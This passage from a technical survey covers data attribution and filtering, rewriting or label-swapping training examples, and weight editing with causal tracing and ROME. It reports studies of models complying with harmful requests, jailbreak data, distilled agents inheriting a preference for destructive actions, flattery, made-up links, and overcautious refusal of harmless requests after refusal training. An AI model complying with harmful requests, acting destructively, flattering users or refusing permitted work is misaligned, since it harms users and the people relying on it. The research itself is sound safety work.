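The best evidence that filtering can work on a behaviour nobody planted comes from Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. They studied a fault in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the OLMo series. The model had refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but it complied with them after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

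Xiao and Aranguri built a probe from the difference between the model's activations on complying and refusing answers, and used it to rank all 378,000 preference pairs. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training reduced harmful answers by 63%. For a removal of this size, the probe worked better than random selection, a language-model judge and a gradient-based method, but the judge and the gradient-based method worked better for the smallest removals. The filtered model did no worse on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal. Relabelling the same pairs instead of removing them reduced the behaviour even more.

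The answers in the preference data came from 20 language models. Leaving out the four worst sources reduced harmful answers by 84%, so much of the problem came from an identifiable part of the data. The behaviour was also a change in when the model refuses, and refusal was the only behaviour Rosser and Lee could filter.

### Finding rare unsafe examples

Harmful documents are often a tiny part of a dataset, but Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* that even small amounts of unsafe training data can make a model behave harmfully. The version published at ICML 2026, *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, reports that most words in an unsafe answer are harmless and add noise when whole texts are compared. Giving these words less weight improved detection of jailbreak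 data and gender bias, and the method outperformed existing approaches, most of which were moderation classifiers. Yu and colleagues found a similar dilution problem when tracing invented facts.

In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid between 66 and 97 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and measured how well each method ranked the unsafe ones above the rest. Their measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect separation and about 0.01 for a random order. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gradient-based method LESS averaged 0.63, while Wildguard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, averaged 0.83.

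Jiao and colleagues then added about 100 examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. The score for LESS fell to 0.37, while Wildguard's barely changed. The attribution methods failed to distinguish unsafe answers from refusals to answer similar questions. A filter with this flaw could make the model less safe by removing examples that teach it to refuse.

They also retrained models without the refusals in the data, after removing the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that received the worst possible safety grade.

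| Source of the unsafe examples | Nothing removed | Top 30 by LESS removed | Top 30 by Wildguard removed | All unsafe examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 40.7 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| XSTest-response | 86.0 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 62.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 60.0 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 56.0 |

The LESS filter produced a lower rate than the Wildguard filter in all three rows and for two smaller models, even though Wildguard was usually better at recognising the unsafe examples. The same happened with EK-FAC and the activation method, where the method that was better at finding labelled examples had a smaller effect on the model. Attribution may select the unsafe examples that the model learned most from.

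These differences are uncertain, however. For ToxicChat, removing 30 examples with LESS appeared to make the model safer than removing all 97 unsafe ones, which probably reflects noise. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 10 to 30 prompts, with five answers to each. Jiao and colleagues also did not compare these filters with random removal. Removing 30 examples at random would eliminate very few unsafe ones, but repeating it several times would show how much the results vary between training runs.

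### When the ranking is wrong

Filtering can also fail when a few documents cause the behaviour but the attribution method doesn't find them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful answers. The model then complied with about 91% of other harmful requests, up from 0.24%. Mixing in 230 ordinary examples barely lowered the rate, while training only on ordinary examples gave a rate of 0.48%, so the 20 harmful answers were clearly responsible as a group.

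Li and colleagues then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned model and checked whether the highest-scoring training example was one of the 20. When half of the training data was harmful, three influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time. When 8% was harmful, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. Simply comparing activations was right 97.7% of the time.

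Li and colleagues did not retrain after filtering, but a filter built on these influence scores would have been unlikely to remove the right documents. A better ranking was available, so this is a failure of particular attribution methods. Li and colleagues tested approximations that need less compute than EK-FAC, though EK-FAC also did poorly in the control experiment with financial advice.

They give three explanations. With so many parameters, damping can dominate the curvature matrix, so the inverse does little more than rescale the gradients. Fine-tuning may also stop at a point where the gradients are unreliable. Their most general explanation is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful and ordinary fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far, by about 0.13 in their units, but only harmful fine-tuning made the model comply.

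This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence score depends on the direction in which an example moves the parameters as well as the distance. The formula multiplies the movement by the target gradient, so two equally large movements can have very different scores.

### Concentrated and diffuse causes

One possible reason for the mixed results is that some behaviours come from a small part of the training data and others come from nearly all of it. Suppose that effects add up, and let $C(s)$ be the share of a behaviour's total effect that comes from the most influential fraction $s$ of the documents. A filter with a perfect ranking removes $C(s)$ of the effect, while random removal takes away $s$ on average. The most that attribution can gain over random removal is therefore

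$$C(s) - s.$$

The table shows what happens when an engineer removes 10% of the documents.

| How the effect is distributed | Removed by a perfect filter | Removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of documents cause 90% of it | 91% | 10% |
| Effects range evenly from zero to twice the average | 19% | 10% |
| Every document has the same effect | 10% | 10% |

In the middle case, even if an attribution method ranked every document correctly, with a rank correlation of 1, the filter would still leave 81% of the behaviour. The improvement over random removal would also be hard to detect. If the behaviour started at 50%, random removal would lower it to 45% and the filter would lower it to 40.5%. With 100 yes-or-no test questions, the standard error of that 4.5-point difference is about 7 points.

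If fine-tuning only switches on an existing persona, the effects of individual documents don't add up either. Suppose any 2,000 examples of an assistant at work are enough to switch it on. A filter that removes 25% of 25,000 documents leaves 18,750, so the persona would still appear whichever documents it removed. Removing any single document would have no effect, so there would be no true ranking for an attribution method to find.

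A cause can also be diffuse because a reader cannot see the relevant signal. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from a teacher that had a preference for destructive actions. The researchers used a keyword filter to remove openly destructive examples from the teacher's recorded runs, then had a language model check the rest, which found only one more to remove among 1,200. The student's rate of unwanted behaviour averaged 41.8% over three training seeds after this check, compared with 35.5% before. This increase means little because results varied widely between seeds, and one student went from 8.8% to 27.8% after the removal of that one example. But the student clearly still learned the preference after the filters had removed almost everything that a reader would have called destructive.

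The distinction between concentrated and diffuse causes fits much of the evidence. Filtering worked when researchers had planted harmful examples, and in OLMo 2, where four of the 20 source models accounted for much of the problem. It failed for behaviours that appeared even after training on coding problems alone. But a concentrated cause doesn't guarantee that filtering will work, since the influence methods that Li and colleagues tested missed such a cause. The studies also differ in their models, behaviours and the amount of data they removed, and none measured $C(s)$. Calling a cause diffuse just because filtering failed would be circular.

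The coding test gives more independent evidence, and it needs only one extra training run and no attribution scores. An engineer could fine-tune on data unrelated to the behaviour before computing them. If the behaviour still appears, filtering the remaining fine-tuning data is unlikely to remove it.

The engineer might then have to look at an earlier stage of training. Rosser and Lee repeated part of their experiment on a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training. They fine-tuned it for four times as long so that it would behave like an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, where removing 10% of the documents now had some effect. Training on coding data alone also reproduced less of the behaviour. However, models that showed less of a behaviour often gave fewer usable answers too, so some of the improvement may have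 come from making the assistant worse overall.

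## Changing what influential examples teach

Deleting a training document removes its contribution without teaching the model anything different. If many other documents teach the same thing, as seems true of the assistant habits that Rosser and Lee could not filter out, the model learns it anyway. An engineer can instead keep the document and change what it teaches, for example by replacing a confident answer to an impossible question with an admission that nobody knows. This kind of rewriting worked for Luo and colleagues on examples whose deletion had little effect.

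### Reweighting and rewriting

Deleting an example and doubling it are both forms of reweighting, because they change how much the example counts and leave its content alone. To a first approximation, deletion changes a quantity $f$ by $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$ and doubling changes it by $+\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$, where $\mathcal{I}_f(z)$ is the example's influence score and $N$ is the number of training examples. Rewriting takes out the old version and puts in a new one. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, derive the approximation for doing both at once, which comes to

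$$\text{effect of rewriting} \approx \frac{1}{N}\big[\mathcal{I}_f(z_{\text{new}}) - \mathcal{I}_f(z_{\text{old}})\big].$$

The usual attribution score gives only the second term. In the earlier average of ten values, the 14 has an influence of 9, and the −6 that replaces it has an influence of −11. The formula gives (−11 − 9)/10 = −2, the exact change in the average, but calculating it requires the −11 as well as the 9.

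The missing term can reverse the order in which examples are worth changing. Suppose an engineer wants a model to abstain, or decline to answer, more often when it has no reliable answer. If every rewritten response would have an influence of +6 on abstention, rewriting examples with old scores of −1, 0 and +1 would gain $7/N$, $6/N$ and $5/N$ respectively. So the examples that already help most would be worse targets than random ones.

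### One selection, three operations

Luo and colleagues set up their experiment so that only the operation changed while the selected examples stayed the same:

1. Take 64,000 instructions with answers from the Tulu 3 dataset, and four open-weight models: OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B.
2. Collect 300 separate questions that a model should not answer, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question assumes something false. Pair each with a short reply that declines to answer. The target $f$ is the average log-probability of these replies.
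3. Score every training example with EK-FAC and select the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. Each set is 2.5% of the data.
4. Delete a set, double its weight, or keep its instructions and replace its answers with stock replies. One group of replies declines for lack of information, and the other agrees to answer.
5. Retrain from the same base model with the data in the same order, and compare the result with the same operation on 1,600 random examples.

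If the scores estimated the effects of reweighting well, doubling the top set or deleting the bottom set would make the model abstain more, and the reverse operations would make it abstain less. Neither happened reliably. The effects fluctuated during training, did not consistently exceed those of random selection, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Increasing the weights or selecting 3,200 examples instead of 800 or 1,600 did not produce larger effects.

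Rewriting examples could raise or lower abstention, and the effect generally grew with the number rewritten. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on replies that decline to answer.

| Model | Original data | Random set rewritten | Top set rewritten | Bottom set rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
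| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also declined some questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to 71% with the top set, 68% with the bottom set and 73% with random rewriting. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed at about 70%. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, which made up most of the target, and much smaller for subjective or underspecified questions, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

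The rankings were also somewhat useful for other models. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their top sets and 49.5% of their bottom sets, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. When Luo and colleagues used the small model's ranking to choose examples for the other three, rewriting those examples still generally worked much better than rewriting random ones.

### The score says where to act

Influence scores predict the effects of deleting or doubling examples, and both operations gave weak and inconsistent results. The scores do not predict the effect of rewriting examples, so the success of rewriting shows only that they identified examples worth changing.

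The replacement formula helps explain why rewriting examples from either end of the ranking was useful. Rewriting the bottom set worked best in three of the four models, as expected if removing harmful answers and adding helpful ones both help. But rewriting the top set also beat random selection in every model. Under the formula, this can happen only if the new answers have more influence there than they do after random instructions. The likely reason is that an example's gradient depends on its instruction as well as its answer. Rewriting the answer to an instruction that resembles the target questions may therefore be a good way to teach abstention, whatever the original answer was. Ranking by the absolute value of the score, which ignores whether an example is helpful or harmful, also produced some of the strongest effects on OLMo2-1B.

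Luo and colleagues checked part of this explanation by computing influence scores for the rewritten answers, using the model trained on the original data. The scores rose, most of all in the bottom set, where they changed from negative to positive. This agrees with the direction of the behavioural change, but they did not test whether the new scores predicted its size. An engineer with several candidate rewrites could try ranking them by the full difference in the formula, which requires computing one more gradient per candidate.

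Nobody measured the true effects of the individual examples in this experiment, so it isn't a clear case of a correct ranking leading to a failed intervention. The scores may have put the deletion effects in the wrong order, or they may have been roughly right about effects too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

Paulo and colleagues provide better evidence about the ranking in their work on bad advice, where deletion had a modest effect in the predicted direction. They trained 12 models for each filter and found almost the same results when they repeated some of the remaining data to keep the number of training steps constant. They also sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group alone. The most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and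 the least influential tenth produced about 20 points less. The groups in between followed the predicted order fairly well.

That ranking was broadly right, but deleting the top fifth of the examples had lowered misalignment by only about five points, because the remaining bad advice was enough to teach most of the behaviour. Using the same scores to select a tenth of the examples and discard the rest made a much larger difference, because the discarded examples could no longer act as substitutes.

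### Choosing examples by their internal representation

A simpler way to find examples about unanswerable questions is to look for them in the model's activations. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. This gave them a direction for unanswerability, and they measured how far each training example lay along it. Examples from both ends of the influence ranking lay further along this direction than the average example, but they weren't the most extreme ones.

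The researchers then rewrote the examples that lay furthest along the direction. Choosing examples this way worked about as well as selecting by influence when the new answers taught the model to stop abstaining, but it brought little improvement when they taught it to abstain. Many of those examples probably already had answers that declined, so rewriting them changed little. A probe for how unanswerable a question is doesn't measure how much a better answer would add.

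On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by influence score also led to stronger and longer-lasting effects than selecting them by TRAK, gradient size or per-example loss. The comparison left out an obvious alternative, asking a language model to find unanswerable questions that the training data answers anyway. A language-model judge was the best method in Rosser and Lee's control experiment, and it would look directly for examples with room to improve.

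### The cost of teaching refusal

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with a different target, the refusal of harmful requests. The table gives some of the results, and higher numbers are better in every column. XSTest consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model that refuses too much should do badly on it.

| Change to the data | Harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreaks (Do-Anything-Now) | XSTest |
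|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.516 |
| Random set rewritten as refusals | 0.795 | 0.673 | 0.504 |
| Top set rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.252 |
| Bottom set rewritten as refusals | 0.831 | 0.700 | 0.368 |
| Top set doubled | 0.779 | 0.660 | 0.536 |
| Bottom set deleted | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.516 |

Doubling the top set and deleting the bottom set should both have strengthened refusal, but both slightly lowered the two safety scores. Rewriting the top set to strengthen refusal reduced failures on WildJailbreak from about 21% to 12%, but halved the XSTest score to 0.252. Rewriting the same examples to weaken refusal weakened it substantially, and XSTest also fell to 0.252, so the lower score may not reflect excessive refusal alone.

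Luo and colleagues attribute this overcaution to their broad target, which mixed many kinds of harmful request. Pairing 1,600 random instructions with stock refusals barely changed XSTest results, so the number of refusals can't be the whole explanation. The instructions selected by influence score may have been close to the line between harmful and harmless, where blanket refusals do the most to make a model overcautious. An engineer could check each selected instruction before deciding whether to teach the model to refuse it.

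### Swapping preference labels

Rewriting an example takes less work with preference data, because each example already contains two answers. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B's tendency to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. They compared deleting preference pairs with swapping their labels, so that the accepted answer became the rejected one.

They built their probe from 150 prompts on which preference training had introduced the fault. They then scored each pair by comparing the probe's direction with the difference in activations between the pair's accepted and rejected answers. Kowal and colleagues show that simple probe-based scores like these are first-order approximations of influence on a concept, so the ranking is related to an influence ranking even though it uses no gradients.

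Many of the highest-ranked pairs looked mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the accepted answer was the poem and the rejected answer was a refusal. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern. In one, the accepted answer was a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. GPT-4o had graded the answers against a rubric to decide which to accept, and the resulting dataset taught both refusal and compliance.

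Swapping the labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, compared with 63% for deleting the pairs. Wizwand's *LLM Safety on Safety Evaluation Set*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 1.66% as the lowest harmful-response rate. If that is the rate after swapping, the rate was about 7.5% for the model trained on the original data and about 2.8% after deleting, so swapping and deleting differed by only about one percentage point on 120 prompts. But swapping also worked better than deleting when a language-model judge or a gradient-based method chose the pairs.

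The training loss explains why swapping should be stronger. OLMo 2's preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which in its standard form has the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m).$$

Here $m$ measures how much more the model favours the accepted answer over the rejected one than it did before this stage of training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss pushes $m$ up with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$. After a swap, it pushes $m$ down with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\beta m)$. At the start of training $m = 0$, so both $\sigma$ terms equal one half and the two pushes are equally strong. Deleting the pair removes the upward push, while swapping it also adds an equal downward push.

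Swapping a pair reverses its gradient, so to a first approximation it has twice the effect of deletion, and the original score can predict that effect. The measured benefit was less than double, but deletion gave a 63% reduction, and doubling that would exceed 100%. Performance on school mathematics problems fell slightly as the number of swapped pairs grew. Deletion and swapping both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

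### Other ways to change the lesson

An engineer can also leave the examples as they are and change what the model learns from them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared filtering with three such methods, each aimed at the same unwanted trait:

- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training. The model can then learn to show the trait when asked, and the engineer removes the instruction afterwards.
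- **Steering during training** adds the trait's direction to the activations, so that the model already shows the trait and training has less reason to strengthen it.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a measure of the trait from the reward. If $r$ is the original reward, $s$ is the trait score and $\lambda$ sets the strength, the new reward is $r - \lambda s$.

Researchers planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins in Llama-3.1-8B by altering about 5% of its training data. Four methods could each reduce the traits substantially, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits than the other three.

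Results were mixed for traits that nobody had planted. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which describes the same research, reports that the researchers could predict which behaviours preference training would strengthen or weaken, with an $R^2$ of 0.9. That figure measures predictions about behaviours, so it doesn't establish that they had ranked the training pairs correctly. Their interventions stopped this training from making models more willing to answer harmful requests, while keeping a similar gain in general performance. The interventions only partly reduced a habit of adding web links, almost always made up, to answers on sensitive topics. The researchers had traced this habit to a cluster of training pairs, but Goodfire expects that a full fix will need other methods, such as rewriting the data responsible. The interventions also failed to fully remove flattery of users who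 asked nonsensical physics questions.

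## Choosing which layer of a model to edit

An engineer can correct a single fact in a trained model by editing its weights, without changing the training data, but first has to choose which weights to edit. Each layer of a language model combines attention heads with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each word position separately. The obvious plan is to find the layer where the model stores the fact and edit that layer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) provided causal tracing to find the layer and ROME to edit it.

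### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts the input by adding noise to the subject of a sentence. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors that represent "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
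3. Run it with the same noise, but restore one saved activation at one layer and one word position. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Record how much of the lost probability comes back.
5. Repeat for every layer and position.

The score for each layer and position is

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, activation restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}).$$

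With this prompt, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001 in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.4, that would recover 43% of the loss. Restoring the MLP output of a single layer usually recovers very little, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers at once.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

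### The ROME edit

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory. A vector $k$ that represents the subject acts as a key, and the output $v = Wk$ is the value that the model looks up. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Compute the key $k_*$ by averaging the input to $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle" over several texts.
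2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to what the model thinks the Space Needle is.
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The edit also changes the value for any other key $k$ along the same direction, in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$. If $C$ were the identity matrix, a key at right angles to $k_*$ would still produce its original value.

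This formula doesn't use tracing effects, and an engineer can apply it at any layer. Meng and colleagues chose where to apply it by tracing, then checked the choice by editing GPT-2 XL at different layers and positions. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best around layer 18, within the range they had identified by tracing. But this comparison used averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in the same region even if a fact's own tracing results are useless for choosing where to edit it.

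### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested the link for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true answer with a false one. They traced each fact, then used ROME to insert the false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score:

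$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{false answer})}.$$

A score of 1 means the edited model assigns probability 1 to the false answer. Hase and colleagues scaled the tracing effect similarly, so 1 means full recovery of the lost probability.

Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, had an average rewrite score of 99%, even though many facts had their largest tracing effects at layers 1–3 or 16–20. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score at layer 6 was −0.13, so edits there tended to work very slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

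Hase and colleagues also used regressions to predict the rewrite score. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Using both raised the total to just 94.8%.

This is the clearest example of a correct ranking that fails to guide an intervention. Unlike an influence score, a tracing effect is measured directly, so it ranks the layers correctly for restoring activations. But that ranking was almost unrelated to how well weight edits worked.

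Tracing results depend on the prompt, as they do with other kinds of patching. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located "Paris" at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt about the Eiffel Tower was worded. The layer that matters most for one prompt may not be where the model stores the fact in general.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

Perhaps inserting a false answer is the wrong edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues tried four other edits. Three of these erased the true answer, made the model more confident in it, or trained the model to give whatever answer it had given with a noisy subject. The fourth, Fact Forcing, adds noise to the subject and edits the weights until the model gives the true answer anyway. It has little practical use, but it is the closest to tracing, with the same input and goal, and differs only in changing weights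 instead of activations.

Besides ROME, they used MEMIT, a related method that spreads the edit over several layers, and fine-tuning with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table shows how much of the variance in success each regression explained.

| Edit and measure of success | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, false answer, original wording | 94.7% | 94.8% |
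| ROME, false answer, paraphrased prompts | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| ROME, erasing the true answer | 85.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, false answer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, Fact Forcing | 69.7% | 72.4% |
| Fine-tuning five layers, Fact Forcing | 63.4% | 66.6% |
| ROME, Fact Forcing | 42.2% | 42.5% |

With Fact Forcing and fine-tuning, tracing added about 3 percentage points, and a positive relationship was visible at many layers. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, because the other variants, which changed the target answer or the direction of the edit, made little difference. But the link was still weak, and it almost disappeared when they used ROME for the same task, even though Fact Forcing is designed to match tracing in everything except what it changes.

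### Is there anything left to explain?

Most of the 94.7% explained by the choice of layer comes from the difference between the last layer and all the others. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except 28, the last one, where the size of the reported prediction errors implies an average close to zero. The score drops there because ROME changes the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that change to the position where the model predicts the answer.

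Nearly all the other edits succeeded, so no predictor could have added much. The fairer tests are those where success varied more. For paraphrased prompts, the choice of layer left 72% of the variance unexplained, and tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points of it. This small gain doesn't show that tracing helped, because a negative relationship also improves a regression's fit. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the original wording, paraphrases and similar subjects, larger tracing effects went with somewhat worse edits in most layers.

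The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where tracing should have been most useful. The experiments covered only short factual statements in English and two models with at most six billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge or larger models might behave differently.

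Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose three layers add 1, 6 and 2 to a model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 9. Restoring the second layer has the largest effect, but adding 10 in favour of "Paris" at any of the three layers changes the answer. Deleting the second layer's contribution does not, because the other two still leave a preference of 3 for "Seattle". In real models, layers also depend on the output of earlier ones. Hase and colleagues left their explanation for others to test.

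They object to using a fact's tracing results to choose the layer, but they still see some use in tracing. It helped show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better at that token than at other positions.

### Side effects and the best layer

An edit can also be bad despite a high rewrite score. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on false facts, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases. But the edits also affected prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed. The original answer remained more likely on only 10% of those prompts, down from 83% before the edits. ROME succeeded on 99.9% of the edits and kept this share at 79%.

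The best layer to edit depends on which effect of the edit matters most. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited GPT-2 XL at every layer. On a set of factual questions, layer 19 was best for inserting the new answer, and layer 29 was best for getting the model to use that answer in related questions. Layer 47, the last in their numbering, was best for leaving unrelated answers unchanged, probably because edits there hardly change anything.

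Datta and colleagues then compared editing the best layer for each fact with editing a single layer for every fact. For GPT-2 XL on the same questions, the single layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 100% when they chose a layer for each fact. The gap was also small in most of their other tests. This supports Hase and colleagues' finding that a fact's own tracing results add little. It also means that engineers can look for one good layer per model, which is easier than finding one for each fact.

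Average tracing effects are a mediocre way to find that layer. Choosing a layer this way led to better edits than choosing at random. But on a dataset of biographies, editing the layer chosen by tracing gave a rewrite accuracy of 69% in GPT-2 XL and 68% in Gemma3-12B, while the best single layers reached 83% and 85%. Trying every layer on about 30 biographies was enough to find layers that did equally well on the rest.

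Datta and colleagues also propose a faster method. For each layer $L$, it adds up

$$\nabla_{\theta_L}\mathcal{L}(\text{old answer})^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_L}\mathcal{L}(\text{new answer})$$

over a sample of facts, where $\theta_L$ stands for the layer's weights, and picks the layer with the highest total after excluding outliers. This took 30 to 60 times less computation than trying every layer, and usually chose better layers than tracing did. On the biographies in GPT-2 XL it reached 75%, still well below the best layer.

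Tracing may do better when the alternative is a poor default. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers of a Gemma3 model that handles images and text. Tracing raised edit success from 94.8% to 95.2% and one measure of generalisation from 70.9% to 75.0%, but worsened one measure of side effects. The last three layers are a weak baseline, because ROME performs badly at the end of a model.

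An edit can fail even when the layer is well chosen. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Tracing pointed to the same early-to-middle MLPs as in ordinary language models, and edits worked best in an overlapping range of layers. But edits often failed when the new answer was longer than one token. Park and Jo had computed each edit with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in the tokens of an answer like "Inter Miami" at different steps, so it makes some predictions from a partly filled answer. Including partly filled answers in the calculation restored much of the lost performance without moving the edit to another layer.

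### Finding where a model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can help if it finds the components that retrieve a fact, so they looked for the MLPs that do this. Causal tracing instead scores a component by its effect on the final answer. They argue that this favours components that turn a recalled fact into an answer, and that editing those leaves the fact in the model, where a different question might still bring it out.

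They tested this on athletes and their sports, in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those MLPs to assign a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned components chosen by causal tracing, random components and the whole model to make the same change. The localised and random sets had the same number of parameters.

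When they asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, editing the lookup layers produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than the other methods. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still recover almost all the original sports from early layers after the edits guided by tracing.

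Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their evidence for a better alternative is strongest for the athletes, though most methods did about equally well when they changed every athlete in one sport to golf. On CounterFact, edits to the lookup layers also held up best under rewording, but the retraining test didn't show which method was better because none of the models relearned the facts. The experiments compared whole sets of components, chosen partly by hand, so they didn't test whether a higher score for an individual layer predicts a better edit there.

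### Successful edits as evidence of location

Guo and colleagues suggest using edits to test interpretability methods, and Meng and colleagues treat ROME's success as evidence for their account of where models store facts. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show why such evidence can mislead. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a language model, and picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative, and worked far better than adding one at 16 random heads.

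They then replaced this simple edit with the best one they could find, by training small weight changes to favour true answers over false ones. Training only the chosen heads worked about as well as training all the heads, but training the random heads often worked just as well. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the full result, although none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

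The ranking in this experiment came from probes, so it didn't measure causal effects. How useful the ranking appeared depended entirely on the quality of the edit. The simple edit took its direction from the same activations the probes used, which may have given the chosen heads an advantage. An engineer who improves an editing method may therefore find that a location that used to matter no longer does.

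### Choosing parameters for unlearning

Unlearning means removing some knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, and many unlearning methods also begin by finding the parameters responsible for that knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that if researchers use one attribution method to decide where the knowledge is, they can only test whether other methods agree with it. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing which parameters will store a piece of knowledge before the model learns it.

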